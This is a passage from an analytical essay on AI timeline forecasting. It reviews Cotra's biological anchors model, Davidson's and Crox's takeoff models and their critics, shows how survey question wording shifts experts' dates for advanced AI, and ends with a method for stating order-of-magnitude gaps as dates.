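| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | 4 | 5% |
| Neural network, short to long horizons | 10³¹–10³⁸ | 8–15 | 65% |
| Genome | about 10³³ | 10 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 18 | 10% |

The neural network row combines three anchors, for short, medium and long horizons, weighted 20, 30 and 15 percent. The genome figure assumes one five-year training example per parameter. Cotra gave the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low, in which case she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

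The weights came from judgment, but Cotra used one piece of evidence to rule out low numbers. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI, since DeepMind had used about that much on AlphaStar, a game-playing program, for roughly $1 million. She set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution.

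Her combined distribution had a median of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, which is where Kokotajlo's 12 OOMs came from.

### From 12 OOMs to 2050

Cotra's growth rate depended on the price of computation, the money developers would spend on a training run, and the efficiency of algorithms. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two and a half years. She also expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years.

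Growth is therefore much faster at the start. The rise in spending from $1 million to $1 billion covers three OOMs by 2025, and cheaper chips and better algorithms add another 1.2. After that, the three trends together add about 0.36 OOMs a year, so the remaining 7.8 OOMs take until about 2047.

That rough calculation comes close to Cotra's result. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her model gave a 46 percent chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050. Her overall median was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* quotes a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040.

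### Davidson's feedback loop

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model in a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. His best guess was that this would take four more OOMs of effective compute.

Cotra had extended trends that did not depend on what AI could do. Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that, in his model, AI that can do some of the research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, which shortens the forecast. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten says in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

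Davidson's growth rate also changes for other reasons. In his model, developers can use at most 10 percent of the world's computing power for training, and under his original settings they reach that limit around 2029. The raw computation in the largest training run then grows by only about 25 percent a year. Later, governments and companies "wake up" to what AI could earn, and investment rises again.

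The feedback loop matters most near the end of the gap. In the central scenario of John Crox's updated model (*Takeoff speeds update*, 2025), effective compute grows by about five OOMs between 2022 and 2028 and by another ten in the two years around full automation. Dividing those last ten OOMs by today's rate would greatly overestimate how long they take. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, which is consistent with the start of such a loop, but the scenario's five OOMs a year would be far faster.

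Other forecasters expect growth to slow before it speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can continue until 2030, but it names chip or energy shortages and a loss of investor confidence as credible reasons for a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* expects growth in training computation and the human workforce to slow. Crox lowered the forecast growth of raw computation from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by about 2030, because the data centres would otherwise cost close to $1 trillion.

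### The 12 OOMs at the assumed and measured rates

Alexander's February 2026 retrospective uses Crox's report card on Davidson's model. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth. Raw computation had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms had improved threefold. The figure 3.6 appears twice in his account for different quantities, which may be a coincidence or a slip. Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model and 12-fold for Epoch AI's data.

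The table shows what each rate implies for a gap of 12 OOMs in 2020, if growth is constant.

| Growth in effective compute | OOMs a year | Years to cover 12 OOMs | Years added by one more OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (assumed, according to Crox) | 0.40 | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| 3.6-fold (assumed, according to Alexander) | 0.56 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 10.7-fold (measured, according to Alexander) | 1.03 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
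| 12-fold (measured, according to Crox) | 1.08 | 11.1 | 0.9 |

With Alexander's figures, the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Cotra's actual median was later than 2042 because growth in her model slowed after 2025. That growth averaged 2.5-fold a year over the 30 years to 2050, the same as Crox's figure for Davidson.

Comparing yearly multiples can exaggerate the effect of such a correction. Crox writes that AI inputs have been growing five times faster than Davidson's model estimated, because a yearly multiple of 12 is about five times 2.5. But the wait is the gap divided by the OOMs gained each year, and that rate is only 2.7 times higher, at 1.08 instead of 0.40. A reader who divided the 30-year wait by five would expect six years, when the corrected wait is eleven.

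Alexander blames algorithmic progress for most of the error. Cotra and Davidson assumed algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 200 percent. If the 3.6-fold total is right, correcting only this term raises it to 8.3-fold and cuts the wait from 21.6 years to 13.1. That accounts for 8.5 of the 9.9 years between the two forecasts.

### How much the target matters

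An error of one OOM in the target moves the date by 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by one year at 10.7-fold annual growth. At the slower rate, the target would have to be wrong by 5.5 OOMs, or a factor of about 300,000, to move the date by 9.9 years.

But it could easily be that wrong. The central estimates for Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors are 14 OOMs apart, which is 25 years at the slower rate and almost 14 years at the faster one. Her shortest and longest time horizons differ by seven OOMs, or 7 to 13 years. That is more than half of the whole 12-OOM gap, although Alexander writes that the differences between horizons hardly register against a gap that size. The anchors had little effect on her median because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. Alexander says that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely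 changes the result.

Crox changed the target and the rate separately, which better shows how much each contributed to the error in Davidson's model. The original model predicted that AI would be able to do all economic tasks around 2040. Faster growth alone moved that date to late 2034, a lower target alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox's overall estimate, averaged over several scenarios, was 2030.

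Alexander says the 2030 date comes from putting Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model. Crox attributes only about half of the change to those figures, and the rest to cutting the target from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a difference of 3.7 OOMs.

Crox based the lower target on what AI could already do, not on comparisons with the brain. He estimated that the best systems of 2024 had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train and could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1 percent to full automation would take six OOMs, and Crox used this to work out how many remained. He concedes that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to support with data. In his conservative scenario, with 1 percent automated and eight OOMs to cover, the target rises to 10³⁵ and full automation comes around 2036.

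Alexander's diagnosis holds up better for Cotra's forecast. Her 10³⁵ FLOP assumed the algorithms of 2020, while Crox's target assumes those of 2022. Two years of improvement at threefold per year would lower her figure to about 10³⁴, which is 1.7 OOMs above his. If Crox is right, her target was too high by less than two years of growth at the measured rate, and her growth rate was the bigger mistake.

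### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He didn't think the amount of computation in the brain showed how much AGI would need, and he expected someone to discover a new approach that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which went from impossible to build in 1900 to possible by 1920. Yudkowsky argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, researchers looking for better ones would probably find them before then.

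He also suspected that the date had come before the calculation. Platt's law, a joke, says that forecasters always put AI about 30 years away, and the 2020 report gave 2050. Moravec's record fits the law only in part. His forecasts put AI about 10 years away, then 20, then 35 to 45, and finally about 30. After the mid-1980s his date stayed near 2030, but under Platt's law it would have kept moving later.

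In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had estimated when enough computation would be affordable, and neither she nor Open Philanthropy treated that as a complete forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Karnofsky still said the method was the biggest influence on his thinking about dates, apart from his trust in other people's judgment.

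Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. His reason has held up less well, because in Alexander's view progress has come mostly from the steady growth that Cotra described. The main exception is reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and which Alexander considers too small a change to count. Some readers of his retrospective disagree, saying that AI progress sped up even though GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the last. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that methods can change in ways a forecast of training computation misses, though reasoning models still build on the older approach.

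Nobody knows how much computation AGI will take, so we don't know whether the brain is a useful guide. Crox's target of 2 × 10³² FLOP falls within the range of Cotra's neural network anchors, but that range covers seven orders of magnitude, so the agreement gives the target little support.

### Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn on the inputs

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even an extremely expensive method, such as simulating evolution, eventually becomes affordable. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that Cotra's model was still useful because it calculated a date from them. His argument has held up better so far, since AI has advanced quickly without needing decades of further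 progress in chips.

Nostalgebraist's more general point was that one or two numbers decided the result, and that some of them were guesses. His secondary example was algorithmic progress, which Cotra had based on one paper about image classifiers. He complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". His criticism of her forecast has held up very well. The result has to depend on a few numbers, because every term in a model ends up in either the gap or the rate.

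Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used a wide distribution for the target but single values for the rates at which computation got cheaper and algorithms improved. Her uncertainty about the date therefore came almost entirely from the target, and Hobbhahn thought this made the model overconfident. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

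Suppose a forecaster is sure that the gap is 12 OOMs but gives equal chances to yearly growth of 2.5-fold, 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold. The median wait is still 21.6 years, but there is a one in three chance that it is only 11.7 years. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical median. He thinks that using distributions for the growth terms could have raised this figure and helped her see which terms mattered most.

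A distribution would have helped only if it was wide enough, and the evidence available in 2020 would not have made it so.

### Whether the distances drew attention away from the rate

The anchors were much more memorable than the growth rate. Readers argued about a forecast that counted the computation done by animal nervous systems since the Precambrian, which is more exciting than how often better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an image classifier. Cotra wrote that of her model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and even Nostalgebraist raised it almost as an aside.

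The exponents attracted little scrutiny. Alexander's retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, though Cotra's figure was 10⁴¹. The error is a factor of 10,000 and would add about seven years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but it looks small when written in exponents.

Many people who studied the rate did no better than those who neglected it, which suggests that neglect did not cause the error. In the 2010s, the computation used in the biggest projects doubled every 3.5 months. *On AI and Compute* cites the researcher Ryan Carey as arguing that even the largest companies could not keep up that trend for more than about two and a half years. *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that a similar trend would become unaffordable before the end of the 2020s. Both were right that such fast growth couldn't last, but a reader could easily have concluded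 that growth would be slower than it turned out to be.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters directly about spending and prices. Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by 2024, and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025. An Epoch AI estimate quoted in the comments on Crox's post puts the cost of training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, at $400 million. By that estimate, Cotra's spending forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5, and the tournament's was too low by a factor of 11.

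Algorithmic progress was harder to study because almost nobody had measured it. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match an early image classifier had halved about every 16 months. The only other systematic study she knew of, from 2013, suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's because researchers can work directly on improving results on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet test improvements on a transformative model.

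That argument was sensible, but its conclusion was in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and fast at the frontier.

The table holds growth in raw computation at 2.8-fold a year, the rate implied by Alexander's figures, and varies only the rate of algorithmic progress. This separates Cotra's choice from the limits of the evidence.

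| Algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Years to cover 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 21.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months | 1.7-fold | 18.0 |
| The fastest halving time in the 2013 study, 13 months | 1.9-fold | 16.7 |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 3-fold | 13.1 |

Cotra's decision to go below the published figure accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 years. The other 4.9 come from the difference between the best study of 2020 and Epoch AI's later estimate. With more time on the existing papers, she might have recovered the 3.6 years, or almost five if she had trusted the fastest figure. To do better, she would have needed to commission new measurements or assume the truth might lie well outside the published range.

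So the difficulty of measuring the rate explains more of the error than neglect does, though the two are connected. Someone who noticed that raising the rate from 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold moved the date as much as a 2.7-OOM change in the target would have had a good reason to fund better measurements. The striking distances in OOMs may have made that reason less obvious. No experiment has tested this, and the history would look the same if Cotra had worked on the questions she found most tractable.

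In Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion under the retrospective, a commenter suggests another explanation, that social pressure had already fixed a reasonable-sounding date. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might unconsciously have adjusted something else to compensate. The commenter notes that her 2022 update moved toward the opinions of people around her, and that she attributed it largely to further thought and conversation, not to events. The reply is that she had only one usable study and got most other inputs about right, which left little room for adjustment. The commenter answers that there was room, because the 2022 update shortened her forecast through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. But the commenter concedes that Cotra can't have been following the period's big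 shift in opinion, which came with the release of ChatGPT, after her update.

The rate is still hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to add up the gains from individual inventions. It attributes a two- or threefold improvement to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, and less than 1.5-fold to five other well-known changes combined. Crox acknowledges that some of what Epoch AI counts as better algorithms may be better training data. Critics also say that Epoch AI confuses running existing models more efficiently with improving new, larger ones. To allow for that criticism, Crox includes a conservative scenario in which algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year. With raw computation growing at the measured rate of 3.6-fold a year, the 12 OOMs would then take 16.4 years instead of 11.7.

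## How question wording moves experts' dates for advanced AI

Cotra calculated her date from a gap and a rate, so readers could check both numbers. Other expert forecasts come from surveys in which AI researchers write down a year or a probability. Several survey teams have randomly split their respondents into groups and worded the questions differently for each. Their results are the most direct evidence that wording changes the dates experts give.

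### Giving years or giving probabilities

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those it had contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

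Half of the respondents got a fixed-probability question and gave the number of years until the chance of advanced AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half got a fixed-year question and gave the chance that advanced AI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Answers to either question are points on a curve of probability over time, so two random halves of a large group should produce about the same curve.

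In the 2023 survey, the 875 people who gave years put a 50 percent chance of advanced AI 17 years away, while the 837 who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Pooling the two groups gives 24 years, the源 of the widely quoted date of 2047. The 17-year difference between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the pooled date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT was released in that period. If training computation kept growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, it would grow by about 12 orders of magnitude in 17 years, as much as the whole gap in Cotra's forecast.

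Grace and colleagues got these figures by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The difference is not a product of that processing, because it also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates. These are the medians, with the survey's separate question about occupations in the second row:

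| Event | Years given for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chances given for fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations can be automated | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For every task, the fixed-year form doubles the wait at both points where the answers can be compared, from 5 years to 10 and from 20 years to 40. For occupations, the answers can be compared only at the 10 percent chance, where the wait grows by a quarter, from 40 years to 50.

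Researchers disagree with each other by more than this. Among those who gave a year for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task, the middle 70 percent of answers ran from 7 to 50 years away. But a large sample partly averages out personal differences and leaves the effect of wording in place.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in a survey from late 2019. The main sample of 289 researchers forecast a slightly easier event: machines doing more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The fixed-probability form produced timelines 57 percent shorter than the fixed-year form. In an analysis that included both question form and respondents' personal characteristics, only question form significantly predicted timeline length.

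The same team also resurveyed people from a 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Each person got the same form of the question both times, so a change in form could not explain a change in date. The group's 50 percent date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, the change was not statistically significant.

Nobody has established why the fixed-year form gives later dates. The years printed in the question may act as anchors, since someone who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" could take that as the sensible range. The probabilities in the other form could act as anchors too. The result also loosely parallels the epidemic experiments, in which students underestimated the number of cases but estimated the time well. Researchers asked to picture AI in 20 years may likewise picture too little progress.

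Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate. The survey's shorter-term questions, which asked about 39 specific tasks in both forms, could help settle this. AI can already do many of those tasks, so someone could check which group's dates were closer.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In an October 2025 post, *FAQ*, Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon" and that the surveys keep every form of a question because earlier rounds had shown that the form matters.

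### A survey that found no difference

The effect doesn't always appear. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used both forms of the question in May 2024 to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, such as the ability to see or feel pain.

| Group | Median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance by 2024, 2034 and 2100 |
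|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1%, 25% and 70% |
| US adults | 2030, 2050 and 2075 | 5%, 30% and 60% |

After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities (p = 0.88). The raw medians look less consistent. Among AI researchers, the median forecast reached a 90 percent chance by 2100 when they gave years, but only 70 percent when they gave probabilities. The gap was larger among the public.

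Part of this has a simple explanation. People who gave years could not answer "never", although the median member of the public thought there was a 25 percent chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Anyone who believes that has no honest year to give for a 90 percent chance. (In the AI Impacts survey, people could write "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years.)

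The fixed-date form also asked about no dates between 2034 and 2100, so the year in which the chance reached 50 percent depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. If the researchers' median chance rose in a straight line between those dates, it would pass 50 percent around 2071, two decades after the other group's answer of 2050. A different curve could remove most of that difference. I therefore treat this survey as weak evidence against the framing effect, and it concerns a different event from the others.

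### Every task or every occupation

Describing the event itself differently changes the forecast more. Grace and colleagues asked 774 of their respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast was a 50 percent chance of this by 2116, which is 69 years later than the 2047 forecast for every task.

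The date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, as it is here. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual has necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two groups' forecasts can't both be right if the words mean what they seem to mean.

Respondents may not have read the questions about tasks and occupations as describing the same event. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". People may also have answered the occupation question as if it asked when employers would replace their workers, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. And only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would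 continue undisrupted. If respondents had different events in mind, the gap in dates reflects a difference in meaning, and each group could be consistent.

The order of the questions could also produce a framing effect. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that, so they had just thought about one of the hardest cases when they reached the main question. People asked about "every task" get no such prompt and may think of typical tasks instead.

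Both explanations probably contribute, and the survey cannot separate them. A follow-up survey could ask the same warm-up questions and state the same assumption about science before asking about either event. Any remaining difference would have to come from the words "task" and "occupation". Asking respondents whether one event implies the other would then show whether they had read the words differently or had missed the connection.

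The choice of question also affects which way expert opinion seems to be moving. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task moved from 2061 to 2060, while the date for all occupations moved from 2138 to 2164. Both moved earlier in 2023.

Adamczewski found that writers had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. He recommends combining the two, which under his method gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. This stops writers from picking whichever date suits them. But if the two questions describe different events to respondents, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. He also found that opinion about occupations was split, with many respondents' curves near zero for the year 2100 and many others near 100 percent, so a date in the middle describes few people's views.

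### Hanson's question about how far AI has come

Some forecasters ask about progress instead of dates. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson asked people who had worked in a field of AI for 20 years how far their field had come in that time, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human level. He guessed 5 to 10 percent for his own area. The first few people he asked roughly agreed and had not noticed any acceleration.

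If progress is linear, covering 10 percent of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years implies 200 years in total, and covering 5 percent implies 400. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates.

Hanson kept collecting answers until 2017, and they varied widely. Wendy Hall said computer-assisted training had come less than 1 percent of the way to human level, which implies more than 2,000 years. Claire Cardie said natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way, which implies 100 years. Boi Faltings said programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level 20 years before. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can redefine a field around whatever has gone well.

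AI Impacts put a similar question in its own surveys. It asked respondents to consider where their area was when they started (A), where it is now (B) and where it would need to be for human-level ability (C), and then to say what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extends these answers in a straight line:

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 to human level |
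|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal sample | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

In the 2023 survey, the median was 19 years, close to the 24 years people gave when asked directly about every task and far below the 93 years they gave for all occupations.

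AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may be too impressed by recent progress, but acceleration would produce the same pattern. Suppose a field has 1 percent of what it needs and doubles that every five years, so that it has 16 percent after 20 years. A researcher who was there from the start has seen it gain 15 percentage points in 20 years, and at that average rate the remaining 84 points would take another 112 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen it gain 8 points, and at that rate the rest would take about 53 years. If the doubling continues, the field will get there in about 13 years. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said that progress in their area had sped up.

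The 372-year figure also implies an absurd amount of computing power. At the pace Aschenbrenner gives for Moore's law, 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade, computers would improve by 37 to 56 OOMs in that time. Even Cotra's evolution anchor is only 18 OOMs above GPT-3. Chips can't improve at the Moore's law pace for four centuries, so the conditions behind the past 20 years of progress would not last long enough for a straight-line extrapolation to mean much. This is true even if ideas are the bottleneck and no amount of computation would replace them.

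### Kurzweil's one percent

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, uses a small percentage to argue for an early date. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take 15 years. As he tells it in Fortune, only 1 percent of the genome had been read after seven years, and critics said the project would never succeed. But the amount finished was doubling every year, and seven more doublings would take 1 percent past 100, so the project was about seven years from the end.

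If the first 1 percent of the work took seven years, a critic who assumed it would continue at the same pace would have expected the rest to take another 693 years. Going from 1 percent to 100 percent is a gap of two orders of magnitude (OOMs), or about 6.6 doublings.

Hanson's calculation adds the same number of percentage points each year, while Kurzweil's multiplies the total by the same factor. The percentage is compatible with either. For the genome project, anyone could check which one fit, because scientists could count the letters of DNA they had read. If the total had doubled every year, half of that 1 percent would have come in the seventh year, and the project would have begun with less than 0.01 percent.

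Nobody can count the distance to human-level AI in this way, so it isn't clear what doubling "5 percent of the way" would mean, or even what scale people have in mind when they say it. Suppose a field gains 0.1 OOMs a year, or two OOMs in 20 years. If "10 percent of the way" means that the field has covered two of the 20 OOMs it needs, then 18 remain and the wait is 180 years. If it means that the field has a tenth of the ability or computing power it needs, then one OOM remains and the wait is ten years. Hanson did not ask his respondents which they meant, and they did not say.

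Kurzweil later pointed out a problem with his own genome example: finishing the sequence was only the beginning of the even more daunting process of understanding it. A forecaster who counted doublings would have dated the sequence correctly but could still have set far too early a date for what people hoped to learn from it. The same could happen to a forecaster who counts FLOP to predict when AGI will arrive.

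### An experiment on the wording of a gap

These studies varied how the question described the event and whether people answered with a date, a probability or a share of the distance. None of them described the same gap to two groups of experts, using OOMs for one group and other terms for the other. The studies show that experts' dates can depend on wording, which makes an effect of OOMs more plausible, but they don't show its size or direction.

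Question wording can also change estimates of AI risk. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Answers to differently worded questions were almost six OOMs apart, and were much lower when people first saw example odds for unlikely events. AI researchers' answers seem to depend less on wording, since three versions of a question about human extinction in the 2023 survey gave medians of 5, 10 and 5 percent, but none of those versions included example odds.

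A direct test could start with arithmetic. Participants would read that a quantity is certain to keep growing at its present rate, and would estimate when it will reach a target. Each would see one of these descriptions:

| Gap | Growth |
|---|---|
| 4 OOMs short | 0.7 OOMs a year |
| 13.3 doublings short | one doubling every 5.2 months |
| 10,000 times short | fivefold a year |
| 0.01% of the target reached | fivefold a year |

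The correct answer is about 5.7 years in every case, so the experiment would show which descriptions lead people to overestimate or underestimate the time. It should state the gap and the growth rate in matching terms, as here, or it would partly measure how well people convert units.

Next, other participants would forecast a real AI milestone from the same four descriptions, with past growth given but no promise that it will continue. A difference between their forecasts would be harder to interpret, because participants could infer something from the writer's choice of description. To test this, the experimenters could tell half of the participants that a computer had picked the description at random. The difference would disappear in that half if it came from such inferences, and remain if it came from the description itself. Participants should also say how fast they expect the quantity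 to grow in each coming year, which would show whether their dates follow from their own beliefs.

Half of each group should give years and half should give probabilities, since that choice alone can double the predicted wait for advanced AI. Another version could add "only" or "still" to the description of the gap, to compare the effect of those words with the effect of the unit.

The experiment would not need to be large. If the logarithms of people's answers follow a bell curve, the spread from 7 to 50 years in the AI Impacts survey implies a standard deviation of about 0.41 OOMs. An 80 percent chance of detecting a twofold difference in the wait would then require about 30 people per description, and the same chance of detecting a 25 percent difference would require about 280. AI Impacts already randomly assigns versions of its questions to more people than that, so it could add this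 experiment to its next survey.

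## How to state an order-of-magnitude gap in a forecast

Nobody has run that experiment, so nobody knows which description of a gap leads readers to the most accurate dates. A forecaster can work around this by giving readers everything they need to calculate a date themselves. That takes five steps:

1. Name the quantity and the target, and measure both in the same unit.
2. Give a range for the gap.
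3. Give a range for the growth rate, and say who measured it.
4. Convert each combination of gap and rate to years, allowing for any expected change in growth.
5. Report the dates as a distribution, and say which assumptions move them most.

In the 12-OOM forecast, Cotra estimated the range for the gap with great care but used single values for some of the growth rates, and those values caused most of the error.

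### Naming the quantity and the target

"Four OOMs from AGI" could refer to raw FLOP, effective compute or the length of tasks an AI can complete. For example, a hypothetical forecaster who means raw FLOP might start from the largest known training run, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimate that it would take about 5 × 10³⁰ to train an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. The gap is 4 OOMs, though the forecaster might consider anything from 2 to 6 plausible.

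A forecaster also needs to specify which stage of a capability's arrival the target refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades. AI may spread much faster, but a forecaster can at best use a gap in FLOP to date the first stage.

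A forecast can use a recognisable event as its milestone, rather than a FLOP count, and still have a measurable gap. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute this requires.

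Some forecasters prefer a vaguer target. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord forecasts AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A critic objected that people could argue for years about whether such an AI had arrived. Ord replied that a crisper milestone, such as AI that can replace 99 percent of remote jobs, requires a further forecast of how it relates to what matters. Forecasters also get stuck on how hard the last few jobs are to automate.

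A forecaster needs a numerical target to divide the gap by a rate, so Ord's target won't work for this calculation. But the forecaster can give a date for a run of 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP and, separately, the chance that such a run would produce the AI in question.

### Nine dates from one forecast

For the growth rate, the forecaster considers 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 OOMs a year. Combining these with gaps of 2, 4 and 6 OOMs gives nine waits, in years:

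| Gap | 0.3 OOMs a year (2-fold) | 0.6 OOMs a year (4-fold) | 0.9 OOMs a year (8-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs (100-fold) | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 OOMs (10,000-fold) | 13.3 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 6 OOMs (1 million-fold) | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |

Counting from December 2026, the dates run from early 2029 to the end of 2046. Readers can't infer this range from "four OOMs" alone.

The figure of 6.7 years appears three times, for three different views of AI. A forecaster who expects a small gap and slow growth gives the same date as one who expects a large gap and fast growth. If both then learned that growth was 0.6 OOMs a year, the first would shorten their forecast to 3.3 years and the second would lengthen theirs to 10. Because forecasters who agree on a date can react to the same news in opposite ways, they have good reason to publish the gap and the growth rate as well.

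To turn the table into a distribution, the forecaster has to assign probabilities to its rows and columns. If the middle gap and the middle rate each get 50 percent and the others get 25 percent each, there is a 31 percent chance that the wait is 4.4 years or less, a 38 percent chance that it is 6.7 years, and a 31 percent chance that it is 10 years or more. This assumes that the gap and the rate are independent.

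Averaging the rates first would give a misleadingly short wait. With a gap of 4 OOMs and equal weights, the average rate of 0.6 OOMs per year implies a wait of 6.7 years, but the three waits average 8.1 years. This is because a rate below the average adds more years than a rate above it by the same amount removes.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows fourfold to sixfold per year (90 percent confidence interval), or 0.60 to 0.78 OOMs. The next table lists Epoch's central figure with other inputs, including one from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects the global supply of AI computing power.

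| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time | OOMs a year | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| World's AI computing power | 2.2-fold | 10.5 months | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Performance of AI chips per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 5.8 |
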